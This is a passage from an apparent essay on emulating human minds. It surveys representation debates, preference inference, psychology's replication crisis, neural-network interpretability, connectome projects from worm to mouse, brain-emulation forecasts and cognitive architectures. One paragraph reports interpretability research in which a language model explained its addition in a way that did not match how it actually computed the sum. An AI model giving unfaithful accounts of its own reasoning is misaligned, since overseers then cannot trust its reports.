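Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the matter. A theory of representation makes predictions only when it also says what processes operate on the representation, so theorists can defend either side by choosing suitable processes. For example, someone who believes people use propositions can say that they store the island as a list of places with links between neighbours, and scan it by following the links one by one. Longer distances take longer because they have more links. More generally, if every state of one representation can be translated into a state of the other and back, then for any process in the first theory, some process in the second does the same job. Anderson thought that only decisive physiological evidence could show which kind of representation people use.

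Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem Anderson had proved did not support his conclusion. He objected, among other things, to the assumption that each theory's states can be translated into the other's. The sentence "the cat is beside the mat" doesn't say which side the cat is on, but a picture has to put it on one side or the other. Translating the sentence into a picture therefore adds a detail, and if someone later misremembers the cat as being on the left, the error may show that they used a picture. Hayes-Roth also denied that propositional theories deserve equal credit just because they can account for the data that support image theories. If distance had made no difference in Kosslyn's experiment, the result would have counted against the image theory, whereas a theory that people store a list of places could have accommodated either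 result.

Speed and effort also help to rule out possible mechanisms. Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* describes three ways to find out whether two lines in a figure cross. One can prove a theorem, solve a pair of equations for the coordinates, or draw the lines and look. All three give the same answer, but for most people drawing is much quicker. A theorist who claims that people unconsciously solve equations has to explain how they do it so quickly. Similarly, a theory in which people translate a description into a picture and back at every step has to account for the time the translation takes.

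Simplicity is a less reliable guide, because theorists disagree about what is simple. Townsend gives the example of search tasks in which practice flattens the rising line. Psychologists often call serial search the simpler explanation of the line before practice. But if people end up searching in parallel, Townsend thinks it simpler to suppose that they did so all along and that practice removed a limit on capacity.

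The physiological evidence that Anderson asked for began to arrive in the 1990s. Kosslyn and others found that forming a mental image often activates parts of the visual cortex that are laid out like the visual field, and that disrupting this area with magnetic pulses slows people's judgements about their images. These results would be surprising if images were only a by-product. Pylyshyn objected that activity in a map-like area doesn't show that the brain reads it as a picture, and that people in the mental-scanning experiment might have known how long real visual scanning takes and reproduced that timing. The two sides still disagree, but a theory of imagery now has to fit brain scans, the effects of disruption and response times, and far fewer theories can fit all three than can fit response times alone.

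### Inferring what someone wants

A copy of a particular person would also need that person's goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, proved that behaviour cannot reveal these by itself. They treat a person's behaviour as the joint product of a goal and a decision procedure, which turns the goal into choices. For any behaviour and any goal at all, some decision procedure leads from that goal to that behaviour. A woman who takes cake in the canteen and leaves the fruit could fit any of these descriptions:

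| Her goal | Her decision procedure |
|---|---|
| She prefers cake | Choose whatever satisfies the goal best |
| She prefers fruit | Choose whatever satisfies the goal worst |
| She doesn't care what she eats | Follow a fixed rule, which is to take the cake |

The second description is silly, but it predicts the same lunch as the first. Watching her for years would not show which is right, because each goal can be extended to cover everything she does. More realistic descriptions have the same problem. She might want to eat fruit and give in when she sees cake, or she might enjoy cake and only claim to want fruit because her colleagues are listening.

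Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest description doesn't rule out the silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states both the goal and the procedure. Any correct pair has to contain enough information to generate all of the woman's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But adding a few lines to that program turns it into any of the silly pairs. For example, one can define her goal as "do whatever this program does" and add the procedure "satisfy the goal". The silly pairs are therefore always among the simplest, or very close to it. A truthful account of a person, with her actual wishes and the particular ways she fails to act on them, will probably be longer.

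Choosing between the pairs requires assumptions about how people's goals relate to what they do. One could assume that people choose better when they are rested and have time to think, so if the woman orders fruit the evening before and takes cake at the counter, her order is better evidence of what she wants. One could also assume that regret is a sign of a mistake, or that people hardly ever try to get what they want least. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. More data can't replace them, because regret is also behaviour, and someone who followed a fixed rule of taking cake and then complaining about it would look just as regretful. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and largely agree on them, so the problem is easy to miss.

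How much this matters depends on what the surrogate is for. A caterer deciding how many slices of cake to order could use any row of the table, because every row predicts the same choices. But a system that orders lunch for the woman has to determine whether taking the cake was what she wanted or a lapse she would like help with.

### Effects that nobody has joined together

This would matter less if psychologists had combined their many experiments into one detailed account, because a model that has to fit hundreds of results at once has much less room to be wrong. Allen Newell complained in 1973 that they had not. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, he commented on symposium papers that he admired individually. He listed close to sixty phenomena that psychologists had discovered and about two dozen either-or questions they used them to debate, such as whether mental processing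 is serial or parallel. Newell doubted that answering such questions one at a time would ever add up to a theory of the mind, since each answer seemed to lead only to more distinctions and more experiments.

He also warned that experimenters should find out which method each participant is using before they average the results, and the memory-search experiments later bore this out. He suggested building complete models of how people do a task, studying one complex task such as chess from every side, or writing a single program that does many different tasks. He pursued the last of these himself, working on a cognitive architecture for the whole mind.

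Newell took for granted that the phenomena on his list were real. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, tested a sample of newer findings in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeating 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to comment on their plans, and chose sample sizes that should have been large enough to detect the effects. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36 per cent of the repeats. The effects in the repeats were on average about half as large as in the originals. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology held up, compared with about a quarter in social psychology.

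A failed repeat does not prove that the first result was false. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues argued in 2016 that some of the repeats differed too much from the originals, and that the project had underestimated how often repeats of true findings would fail by chance. Later projects tested both complaints. *Many Labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 findings with about 15,000 participants in 36 countries and territories, and only about half held up. Chance could hardly explain the failures in samples that big, and the results varied little from place to place. *Many Labs 5* (2020) returned to ten of the 2015 project's studies whose original authors had objected to the plans. It revised the procedures after expert review, but the effects were hardly any larger than before. Colin Camerer and colleagues had somewhat more success, reporting in 2018 that 13 of 21 social-science experiments from *Nature*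 and *Science* held up. The effects again averaged about half their original size.

Basic findings about perception, memory and attention seem to be much more robust. Rolf Zwaan and colleagues (2018) tested nine well-known effects from cognitive psychology online and replicated all nine, even in people who had taken part before. Anyone testing a surrogate human against the published record should therefore choose the findings carefully, since a program that fails to show an effect might be right. But a reliable finding can still reveal little about mechanism. Researchers have replicated Sternberg's straight line for sixty years and still disagree about whether it reflects serial search.

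### Using a very large dataset to test theories

In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021), Joshua Peterson, Tom Griffiths and three colleagues tried another way of deriving theory from behaviour. They studied risky choice, such as choosing between a guaranteed £9 and a coin toss for £20. The coin toss is worth £10 on average, but many people take the £9. According to expected utility theory, the classic account, they do so because the second £10 adds less satisfaction than the first. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky added that losses weigh more than equal gains and that people treat small probabilities as if they were larger. Researchers have proposed dozens of other theories, usually testing them on at most a few hundred choice problems, and many of these theories fit about equally well.

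Peterson and colleagues collected choices between gambles from more than 14,000 people online, covering roughly ten thousand problems. They first trained a neural network to predict how often people would choose each gamble, with almost no restrictions on how it did so. Its accuracy gave them an estimate of how predictable the choices were. They then trained other networks that had to follow a particular theory's assumptions but were otherwise unrestricted. A network restricted to expected utility theory, for example, had to give each amount of money a value and weight it by its true probability, but could learn whatever values fitted best. If such a network still predicts badly, the problem is the theory's assumptions, because training has already found the best version of the theory.

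Prospect theory did better than expected utility theory, and the versions that the computer found did better than the ones people had written. But even the best version fell well short of the unrestricted network. The main cause was both theories' assumption that people value each gamble separately and then compare the two values. The networks predicted much better when the value of one gamble could depend on the other. This advantage would have been hard to see with only a small part of the data, because flexible models need many examples before they outperform simple ones.

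The researchers then looked for a simpler model that did nearly as well as the unrestricted network. The one they found has two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities, and switches between them depending on the problem. People can read and criticise this model more easily than a large network. It is a better theory than the ones before it, but it is again hard to use predictions to choose between two models that predict about equally well. The data also gave only the proportion of people who chose each gamble, so a group of people who each stick to their own method could look like one person who keeps switching.

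A large dataset can also have its own peculiarities. In *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making*, Tobias Thomas, Dominik Straub and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on these online choices predicted choices from a laboratory study poorly, and that networks trained on the laboratory choices did poorly on the online ones. They traced much of the difference to the online participants, who seemed to choose more randomly. Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments, extends the approach well beyond gambles, but its builders also have to separate how people decide from how they behave in paid online tasks.

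## What has been learned by taking chips and nervous systems apart

If psychologists could watch every neuron in a person's head during Sternberg's digit task, they might see whether the comparisons ran one at a time or all at once. But they could not check their conclusion, because nobody knows how the brain does the task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by trying the standard methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

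### A microprocessor in place of a brain

The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I and, in a near-identical version, in the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had removed the casing from one of these chips, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. They then wrote a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as an animal behaviour and each transistor switching on as a neuron firing.

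Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals, which switch on other parts of the chip, such as the circuit that adds numbers. That circuit consists of smaller adders, each of which takes two binary digits and produces a sum and a carry. The smaller adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to a description like this.

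They began with the wiring. An existing program had sorted the transistors in one region into types by how they were connected, as some researchers do with neurons. The types partly matched the transistors' functions, such as holding a value between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and knowing the types doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

Next they removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage in patients or animals. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others, even though they do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game. One that handles a carry, for example, might matter only to a game that needs that carry while starting up. If that game were Donkey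 Kong, a careless researcher might conclude that the transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning, meaning that a unit's activity rises and falls with some feature of the outside world. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them directly controls brightness. They suspect this happened because both brightness and transistor activity changed from one stage of the game to the next. Four more methods gave similarly mixed results.

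| Method | What it found in the chip | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking which of 64 transistors switch on together | Very weak links between pairs but strong coordination across the group, as in real neurons | The reason for the coordination |
| Averaging activity over a region, as many brain recordings do | Rhythms that differed between regions and looked much like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
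| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity | Some true influences, such as that of the registers (small stores for numbers) on the accumulator (the store for results) | It missed the reverse influence in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently |
| Summarising the activity of all the transistors as six underlying patterns | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | What the chip was calculating |

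The wiring map did allow an accurate copy. The simulated chip runs the games, and would do so even if nobody understood how. This supports the idea behind brain emulation, that copying a system doesn't require understanding it. But the copy worked because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor responds to any input, and neuroscientists know much less about how neurons respond.

Defenders of the methods can point to differences between chips and brains, several of which Jonas and Kording accept. Brain areas are more specialised than regions of the chip, so damage to them may be more informative. Starting a game also uses many operations at once. Removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single sum, although it is hard to find a task that makes a brain do only one thing. Defenders can also object that each game's program is stored on a cartridge,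 not in the processor, so nobody studying the processor alone could have found out how Donkey Kong works.

The methods have also succeeded on real nervous systems, especially when researchers had a specific hypothesis to test. In the 1990s theorists proposed that an animal could keep track of its heading with a ring of neurons, around which a patch of activity moves as the animal turns. Recordings from flies later showed such a patch, and in 2017 researchers moved it to new positions by stimulating neurons with light. Jonas and Kording agree that a correct guess about structure would be fairly easy to test. They doubt that enough data and general-purpose analysis will produce the right guess, since this did not happen for the chip even though they had complete data.

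### Neural networks with every weight on view

Grace Lindsay and David Bau proposed in 2023 that neuroscientists should also test their tools on artificial neural networks. These networks resemble brains more than the chip does, because their internal parts are shaped by training rather than designed. Researchers can read every weight (the strength of a connection), record every unit and repeat any experiment exactly. The field that tries to explain how these networks work is called interpretability.

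In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a version of the company's language model Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum roughly, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the units and carrying the 1. That explanation did not match the procedure, which is a reason for caution about treating such accounts as records of how a problem was solved, as Newell and Simon did with their puzzle solver's spoken thoughts.

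Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of the computation. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. Full access to a network also doesn't remove the identifiability problem, because more than one explanation can still fit. In small trained networks, several different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one algorithm can match several parts of a network equally well.

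Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* how hard it is, in principle, to find such explanations. They define a circuit as a set of connected neurons within a network, and call it sufficient if it gives the network's answer by itself. A small sufficient circuit would be a useful explanation because it would let us ignore most of the network. But a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of neurons, so nobody can try them all. The table gives some of their results for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of today's language models.

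| Question about a network | How hard it is to answer |
|---|---|
| Does a circuit below a given size give the network's answer on one particular input? | NP-hard |
| Does one give the network's answer on every possible input? | Probably harder still |
| Would removing some small set of neurons change the answer on one input? | NP-hard |
| Which neurons respond strongly to everything in one set of inputs and weakly to everything in another? | Easy |
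| Can you find any sufficient circuit, and one neuron it can't do without? | Easy |

The last question is easy because one can remove neurons one at a time until the network's answer changes. The neurons left just before the change are a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the neuron whose removal changed the answer. This takes at most 100 steps for 100 neurons. But the circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why a popular automatic method, which removes one component at a time, often finds circuits that look right in tests but turn out to be incomplete or unreliable.

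The easy questions resemble those Jonas and Kording asked about the chip. Looking for neurons that respond to one set of inputs is a search for tuning, and finding a neuron whose removal breaks a circuit is a lesion experiment. Researchers can answer both kinds of question quickly and still not know how the system works.

Like the Ingenia theorem, these results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the problem easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find different circuits. That evidence is fairly weak, since poor methods would also find different circuits if the problem were easy. Questions about a single input can also be translated into SAT puzzles, and existing programs solve many large SAT puzzles quickly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks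 for automatic methods with provable guarantees.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already made a similar argument about brains. They proved that understanding circuits would still be intractable if many practical obstacles to studying them disappeared, and that finding approximate answers would be intractable too. But their proof treats brains as abstract networks, so it is again unclear whether real brains are among the hard cases. The result also doesn't affect copying, since anyone can copy an artificial neural network without understanding it, by copying a file.

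### The worm

Researchers have to reconstruct a brain's wiring because there is no file to copy. They have been doing this longest with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons, less than a tenth of the number of transistors in the chip. John White and colleagues published its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, in 1986. They cut worms into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. The computer they had hoped to use had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons from slice to slice with coloured pens.

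The project took 15 years. The researchers found about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one neuron acts on another by releasing a chemical), 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost at about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or about $5 million in total.

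Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. BAAIWorm, a separate model published in 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, along with a body and its surroundings. Its builders adjusted the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms, and the model then zigzagged towards a chemical as worms do. It doesn't yet learn, sleep or search for food as a real worm does.

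Progress has been slow partly because the map shows where neurons connect but little about what a signal does when it arrives. Researchers have made detailed electrical recordings from only a few of the worm's neurons, so modellers have to guess many of the others' properties. Neurons also communicate without synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that drift between cells and change how they behave, and none of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues review includes them.

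In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the other neurons there responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring map would not have predicted, partly because neurons release some chemicals outside synapses. The wiring itself also varies. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much this affects their behaviour.

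Other researchers have tried to avoid these gaps by training neural networks on recordings of worm brains. Quilee Simeon and colleagues combined recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from how quickly errors fell with more data, that predicting 180 steps ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the model might predict the activity without reproducing the mechanism behind it, in which case they would not call it an "emulation".

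### The fly

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, joined by more than 50 million synapses. When researchers first imaged a whole fly brain in 2018, tracing a neuron took a person about 11 hours, so one person would have needed centuries to trace them all. Software now does most of the tracing, and people spend about 19 minutes per neuron correcting its mistakes. The FlyWire project's map, published in 2024, took 33 person-years of these corrections to complete.

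Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model of the brain with more than 127,000 neurons. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule. Signals from other neurons push its voltage up or down, the voltage drifts back to its resting level when they stop, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is

strength = s × n × W

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, s is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is a single number for the whole brain. W was the only value that the researchers fitted. They set it so that strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

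The researchers then activated other sensory neurons in the model and tested its predictions on real flies. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to particular tastes, and what happens when some of the neurons involved in feeding are silenced or stimulated. It did similarly well for the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. These successes are impressive because the researchers could adjust so little in the model. It left out gap junctions and most chemical signalling, gave every neuron the same basic properties, and assumed that neurons are silent until stimulated.

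The successes also concern circuits that run fairly directly from a sense organ to a movement. Flies court, fight, remember and form lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left, and the model has not been shown to do any of these. The worm may be harder to model in some respects despite its small size, because many of its neurons send graded signals rather than firing and it relies heavily on signals that travel outside synapses.

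Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, where similar circuits repeat in 721 columns. They used a wiring map to fix which neurons connect, then trained the remaining values so that the network could detect motion in film clips. They didn't train it to match recordings from flies, but many of its neurons came to respond as real ones had in earlier experiments. When the researchers changed the wiring or swapped excitatory connections for inhibitory ones, the model did much worse. A wiring map can therefore greatly reduce the number of mechanisms that fit a behaviour, which is what solving the identifiability problem requires.

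In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems seemed to claim much more when it released a video of a simulated fly that moved around a virtual sandbox, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. Futurism reported that the simulation had 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's *Announcement* (2026) looks ahead to human uploads that keep a person's memories and values.

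Eon later explained that it had combined existing models of a fly's brain and body, including Shiu's. (Shiu works for Eon and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so the report's favourable account of his model isn't independent.) *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the simulation seemed to have no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A male fly's nerve cord has about 33,000 neurons, which turn commands from the brain into movements of the legs and wings. If the simulation lacked these neurons, another program must have computed the leg movements, and lifelike walking would be little evidence that the simulated brain was a faithful copy.

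The same critic asked whether the simulated brain had the moving patch of activity that tracks a real fly's heading. Checking for it would be a much better test than the video, because an animator could make a fly look realistic without simulating a brain. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The demonstration added no evidence that anyone had reproduced the mind of a fly, but putting a brain model in a body is still useful because it lets researchers test whether the model can handle the consequences of its own movements.

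### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The largest mammalian map with this level of detail covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It comes from MICrONS, a programme that a US intelligence research agency started in 2016. Press reports put its budget at about $100 million. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare wiring with activity in the same animal. The main results appeared in 2025. Software found the synapses, and people have so far corrected only a small fraction of the reconstructed neurons.

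| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm | about 300 | about 5,000 | 17 | 1986 |
| Whole brain of a fly | about 140,000 | over 50 million | about 360 | 2024 |
| 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain | about 120,000 | 523 million | about 4,400 | 2025 |

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, 1.2 million times that of the one-cubic-millimetre MICrONS sample. The volume of tissue that researchers can map would have to double about twenty times to cover a whole brain. If it doubled every two years, this would take about forty years.

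The images alone would take up 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 trillion gigabytes) for a whole human brain. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points, which take up 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) at two bytes per point. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for the whole brain. They also report compression methods that reduce storage by a factor of up to 128, which would bring the total down to as little as about 19 billion gigabytes.

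Cost makes larger brains harder to map. Recent work on young zebrafish has cost about $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 for the worm. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are bigger and harder to trace than a young fish's. The price would have to fall another thousandfold, to 10 cents per neuron, to bring the total down to $8.6 billion. Researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex but fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

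Even a perfect wiring map would leave out much of what an emulation needs. Electron microscope images show the size of a synapse, which is a rough guide to its strength, but they show little about which chemicals it uses or which receptors respond to them. They also don't show how easily each neuron fires, or how chemicals released elsewhere in the brain change its behaviour. The map is of a dead brain at one moment, so it can't show how connections change as the animal learns. An emulation whose connections couldn't change might keep old memories but be unable to form lasting new ones.

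Researchers would normally fill these gaps by recording from living neurons, but this is even harder to scale up than mapping. They can spend years mapping a preserved brain, but they have to record from a living one quickly and without harming it. The most extensive recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, perhaps 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and about 1 per cent of a mouse's. Most of these recordings are also too slow to catch every time a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

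Their proposed solution is to collect wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same small animals, and use them to learn rules for predicting what a neuron does from its structure. Researchers could then apply those rules to a mammal's wiring map without recording from every cell. This plan works only if the rules for worms, fish and flies also hold for mammals, or if researchers can find new ones from the partial recordings that mammals allow. Nobody has yet shown that either is true.

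### Whether brains come apart into pieces

All of this work assumes that researchers can study the parts of a brain separately and then combine what they learn. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that this assumption is mistaken and that attempts to reverse engineer a brain (to work out how it functions by taking it apart) "must necessarily fail". He criticizes an idea that Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another, so that for short periods each part behaves almost as it would alone. For example, the departments of an office might mostly work separately and exchange a weekly summary.

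Schierwagen thinks the brain isn't like this, because its parts evolved together and constantly affect one another. He discusses the theory that the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, the cortical column, each doing the same basic calculation. The Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a mammal's brain, started from this idea. But researchers found that the number and types of neurons vary between areas and species, and nobody found the calculation that every column was supposed to perform. A single function may also involve many areas, each of which may serve many other functions.

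Schierwagen then makes a more general argument based on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen called a system simple if a computer could simulate every correct model of it, and complex if no model that a computer could simulate, or combination of such models, could capture it fully. Taking a complex system apart destroys something essential that putting the parts back together can't restore. Schierwagen concludes that brains are complex and therefore can't be reverse engineered.

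The conclusion follows if brains are complex in Rosen's sense, but Schierwagen doesn't show that they are. His main evidence is that parts of the brain interact in strong and nonlinear ways, meaning that their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. The 6502 chip is nonlinear too, since many of its logic gates switch off only when both inputs are on, yet engineers can still take it apart, explain each piece and build it again. Jonas and Kording failed to understand the chip even though people had designed it in modules, so failing to understand a system doesn't prove that it lacks separable parts.

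The fly provides more direct evidence against his view. Shiu's model treats the brain as simple neurons with fixed connections, and it predicted the results of experiments on feeding and grooming. Repeating columns also worked well as the basis for a model of the fly's visual system, though the same idea failed for the mammalian cortex. Some parts of brains may therefore be easier than others to understand by studying their components.

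Schierwagen's warning fits the worm better, because chemicals that drift between cells let almost any neuron affect distant ones. These effects add to the work of modeling the worm but don't show that it is impossible, because researchers can measure them and include them in a model. Researchers have already identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs in the worm.

His argument is strongest against the hope of explaining the mind by assigning each ability to its own place in the brain. Brain emulation doesn't depend on that, because an emulation could work even if memory and attention were so mixed together that nobody could say which neurons were responsible for each.

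### Dates for a human emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps to emulating a human brain in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They estimated when $1 million would buy a fast enough computer, which they thought depended largely on how much detail the emulation needs. The date was 2019 if simple firing neurons are enough, which they thought would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second. It was 2033 if the emulation must include the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron, and 2044 if it must also include the cell's chemistry. These dates cover only the computer, and an emulation would also need brain scans and models of neurons.

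In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test. It cost about $600 million, so the estimate for 2019 was far too optimistic about price. But speed may not be the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Simulating 86 billion such neurons would therefore take less than 10¹⁸ operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. About 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest current AI chips could hold that much, although moving signals between them quickly enough would be difficult. Human neurons may also need more computation and memory than mouse neurons.

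Other forecasts went wrong because biology progressed more slowly than expected. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, said in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, and had to infer most of the connections from general rules. According to Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, Eon now wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. The largest map so far covers 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain and current projects aim for 2 or 3 per cent, so Eon would need to map much faster or guess most of the wiring.

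In their executive summary, Zanichelli and colleagues propose an order of work but give no year for a human emulation. They would start with convincing emulations of the worm, the young zebrafish and the fly, partly to learn which biological details matter and partly to justify the cost of larger projects. If work follows that order, the lack of a convincing worm emulation so far is some evidence against the most optimistic dates for a human one.

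Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large investment might speed up progress considerably. AI could help too, and it already does most of the tracing of neurons. But if human emulation has to wait for AI that can trace billions of neurons and work out what each one does, it will probably arrive after machines that can do much of a neuroscientist's job.

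## Models of the whole mind built from psychological theory

If psychologists could write down the procedures people think with, they would not need to map neurons to replicate human thinking. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that a theory of thinking is easy to test when written as a program, because the program predicts which problems a person will solve and the relative time each will take. They also expected the programs one person uses for different tasks to have a lot in common. Finding the common part would be the start of a theory of the whole mind.

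### From the General Problem Solver to Soar

Their own candidate for the common part was the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they wrote in the late 1950s. GPS compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car would reduce, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the father's next goal is to telephone the shop.

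In 1961 Newell and Simon compared GPS with a student who thought aloud while doing an exercise in logic. The program and the student pursued many of the same goals in the same order. But at one point the student realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of a formula, and he went back to correct the step. Nothing in GPS corresponded to this. For every new subject, a programmer also had to tell GPS which actions were available and which differences each one reduced. GPS did not model perception, forgetting or practice.

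In 1973 Newell complained that psychologists' experiments were not adding up to an overall theory of the mind, and in 1990 he called for "unified theories of cognition". He argued that a single system produces everything a person does, so a theory of one part is likely to go wrong unless it also explains how the parts work together. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), contrast psychology with medicine. A specialist in shoulders knows roughly how shoulders and hands work together, but a psychologist who studies decisions may have little idea how they connect with the control of movement.

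Newell's proposal was Soar, a cognitive architecture he built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. A cognitive architecture is a program that embodies a theory of the mind's fixed machinery, such as memory, attention and learning. Soar's knowledge takes the form of if-then rules, which suggest what to do next. If a Soar program is adding 58 and 67 and has no rule for 8 + 7, it reaches an impasse and makes finding that sum a new goal, which it might achieve by counting up from 8. It then stores a new rule that gives 15 immediately the next time. In 1997 Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in place of human pilots in a large American military exercise.

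### A single decision in ACT-R

In 1978, John Anderson argued that behaviour could not show whether people think in pictures or in propositions. He later developed the architecture ACT-R ("adaptive control of thought, rational"). According to *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), he assumed that evolution had made human memory close to optimal for its surroundings. This assumption helps with the identifiability problem because few mechanisms that could fit people's behaviour would also be close to optimal.

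ACT-R has separate modules for seeing, moving the hands, remembering facts and keeping track of the current goal. Each module can put one item at a time into a small store called a buffer. A central set of if-then rules responds only to what is in the buffers. About every 50 milliseconds, one matching rule fires and changes their contents, for example by sending a request to memory. The memory module searches many facts in parallel but returns only one, so ACT-R combines the serial and parallel processing that Sternberg and his critics argued over.

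In 1974 Anderson had people memorise 26 sentences, such as "A hippie is in the park", and then decide whether they had studied various test sentences. Some of the characters and places appeared in one sentence and others in two or three. The more sentences a word had appeared in, the longer people tended to take, which psychologists call the fan effect. The ACT-R Tutorial's *Unit 5* (2005) follows a model through the test sentence "The lawyer is in the store", whose character and place each appeared in only one studied sentence:

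1. Seven rules fire in turn to find the words "lawyer" and "store" on the screen, read them and retrieve their meanings. This takes 520 milliseconds.
2. Another rule takes 50 milliseconds to ask memory for a studied sentence about a lawyer. (A competing rule would ask for one about a store.)
3. Memory returns the sentence, after a delay that depends on its activation.
4. Both words match the test sentence, so a rule presses the "yes" key. This takes 260 milliseconds.

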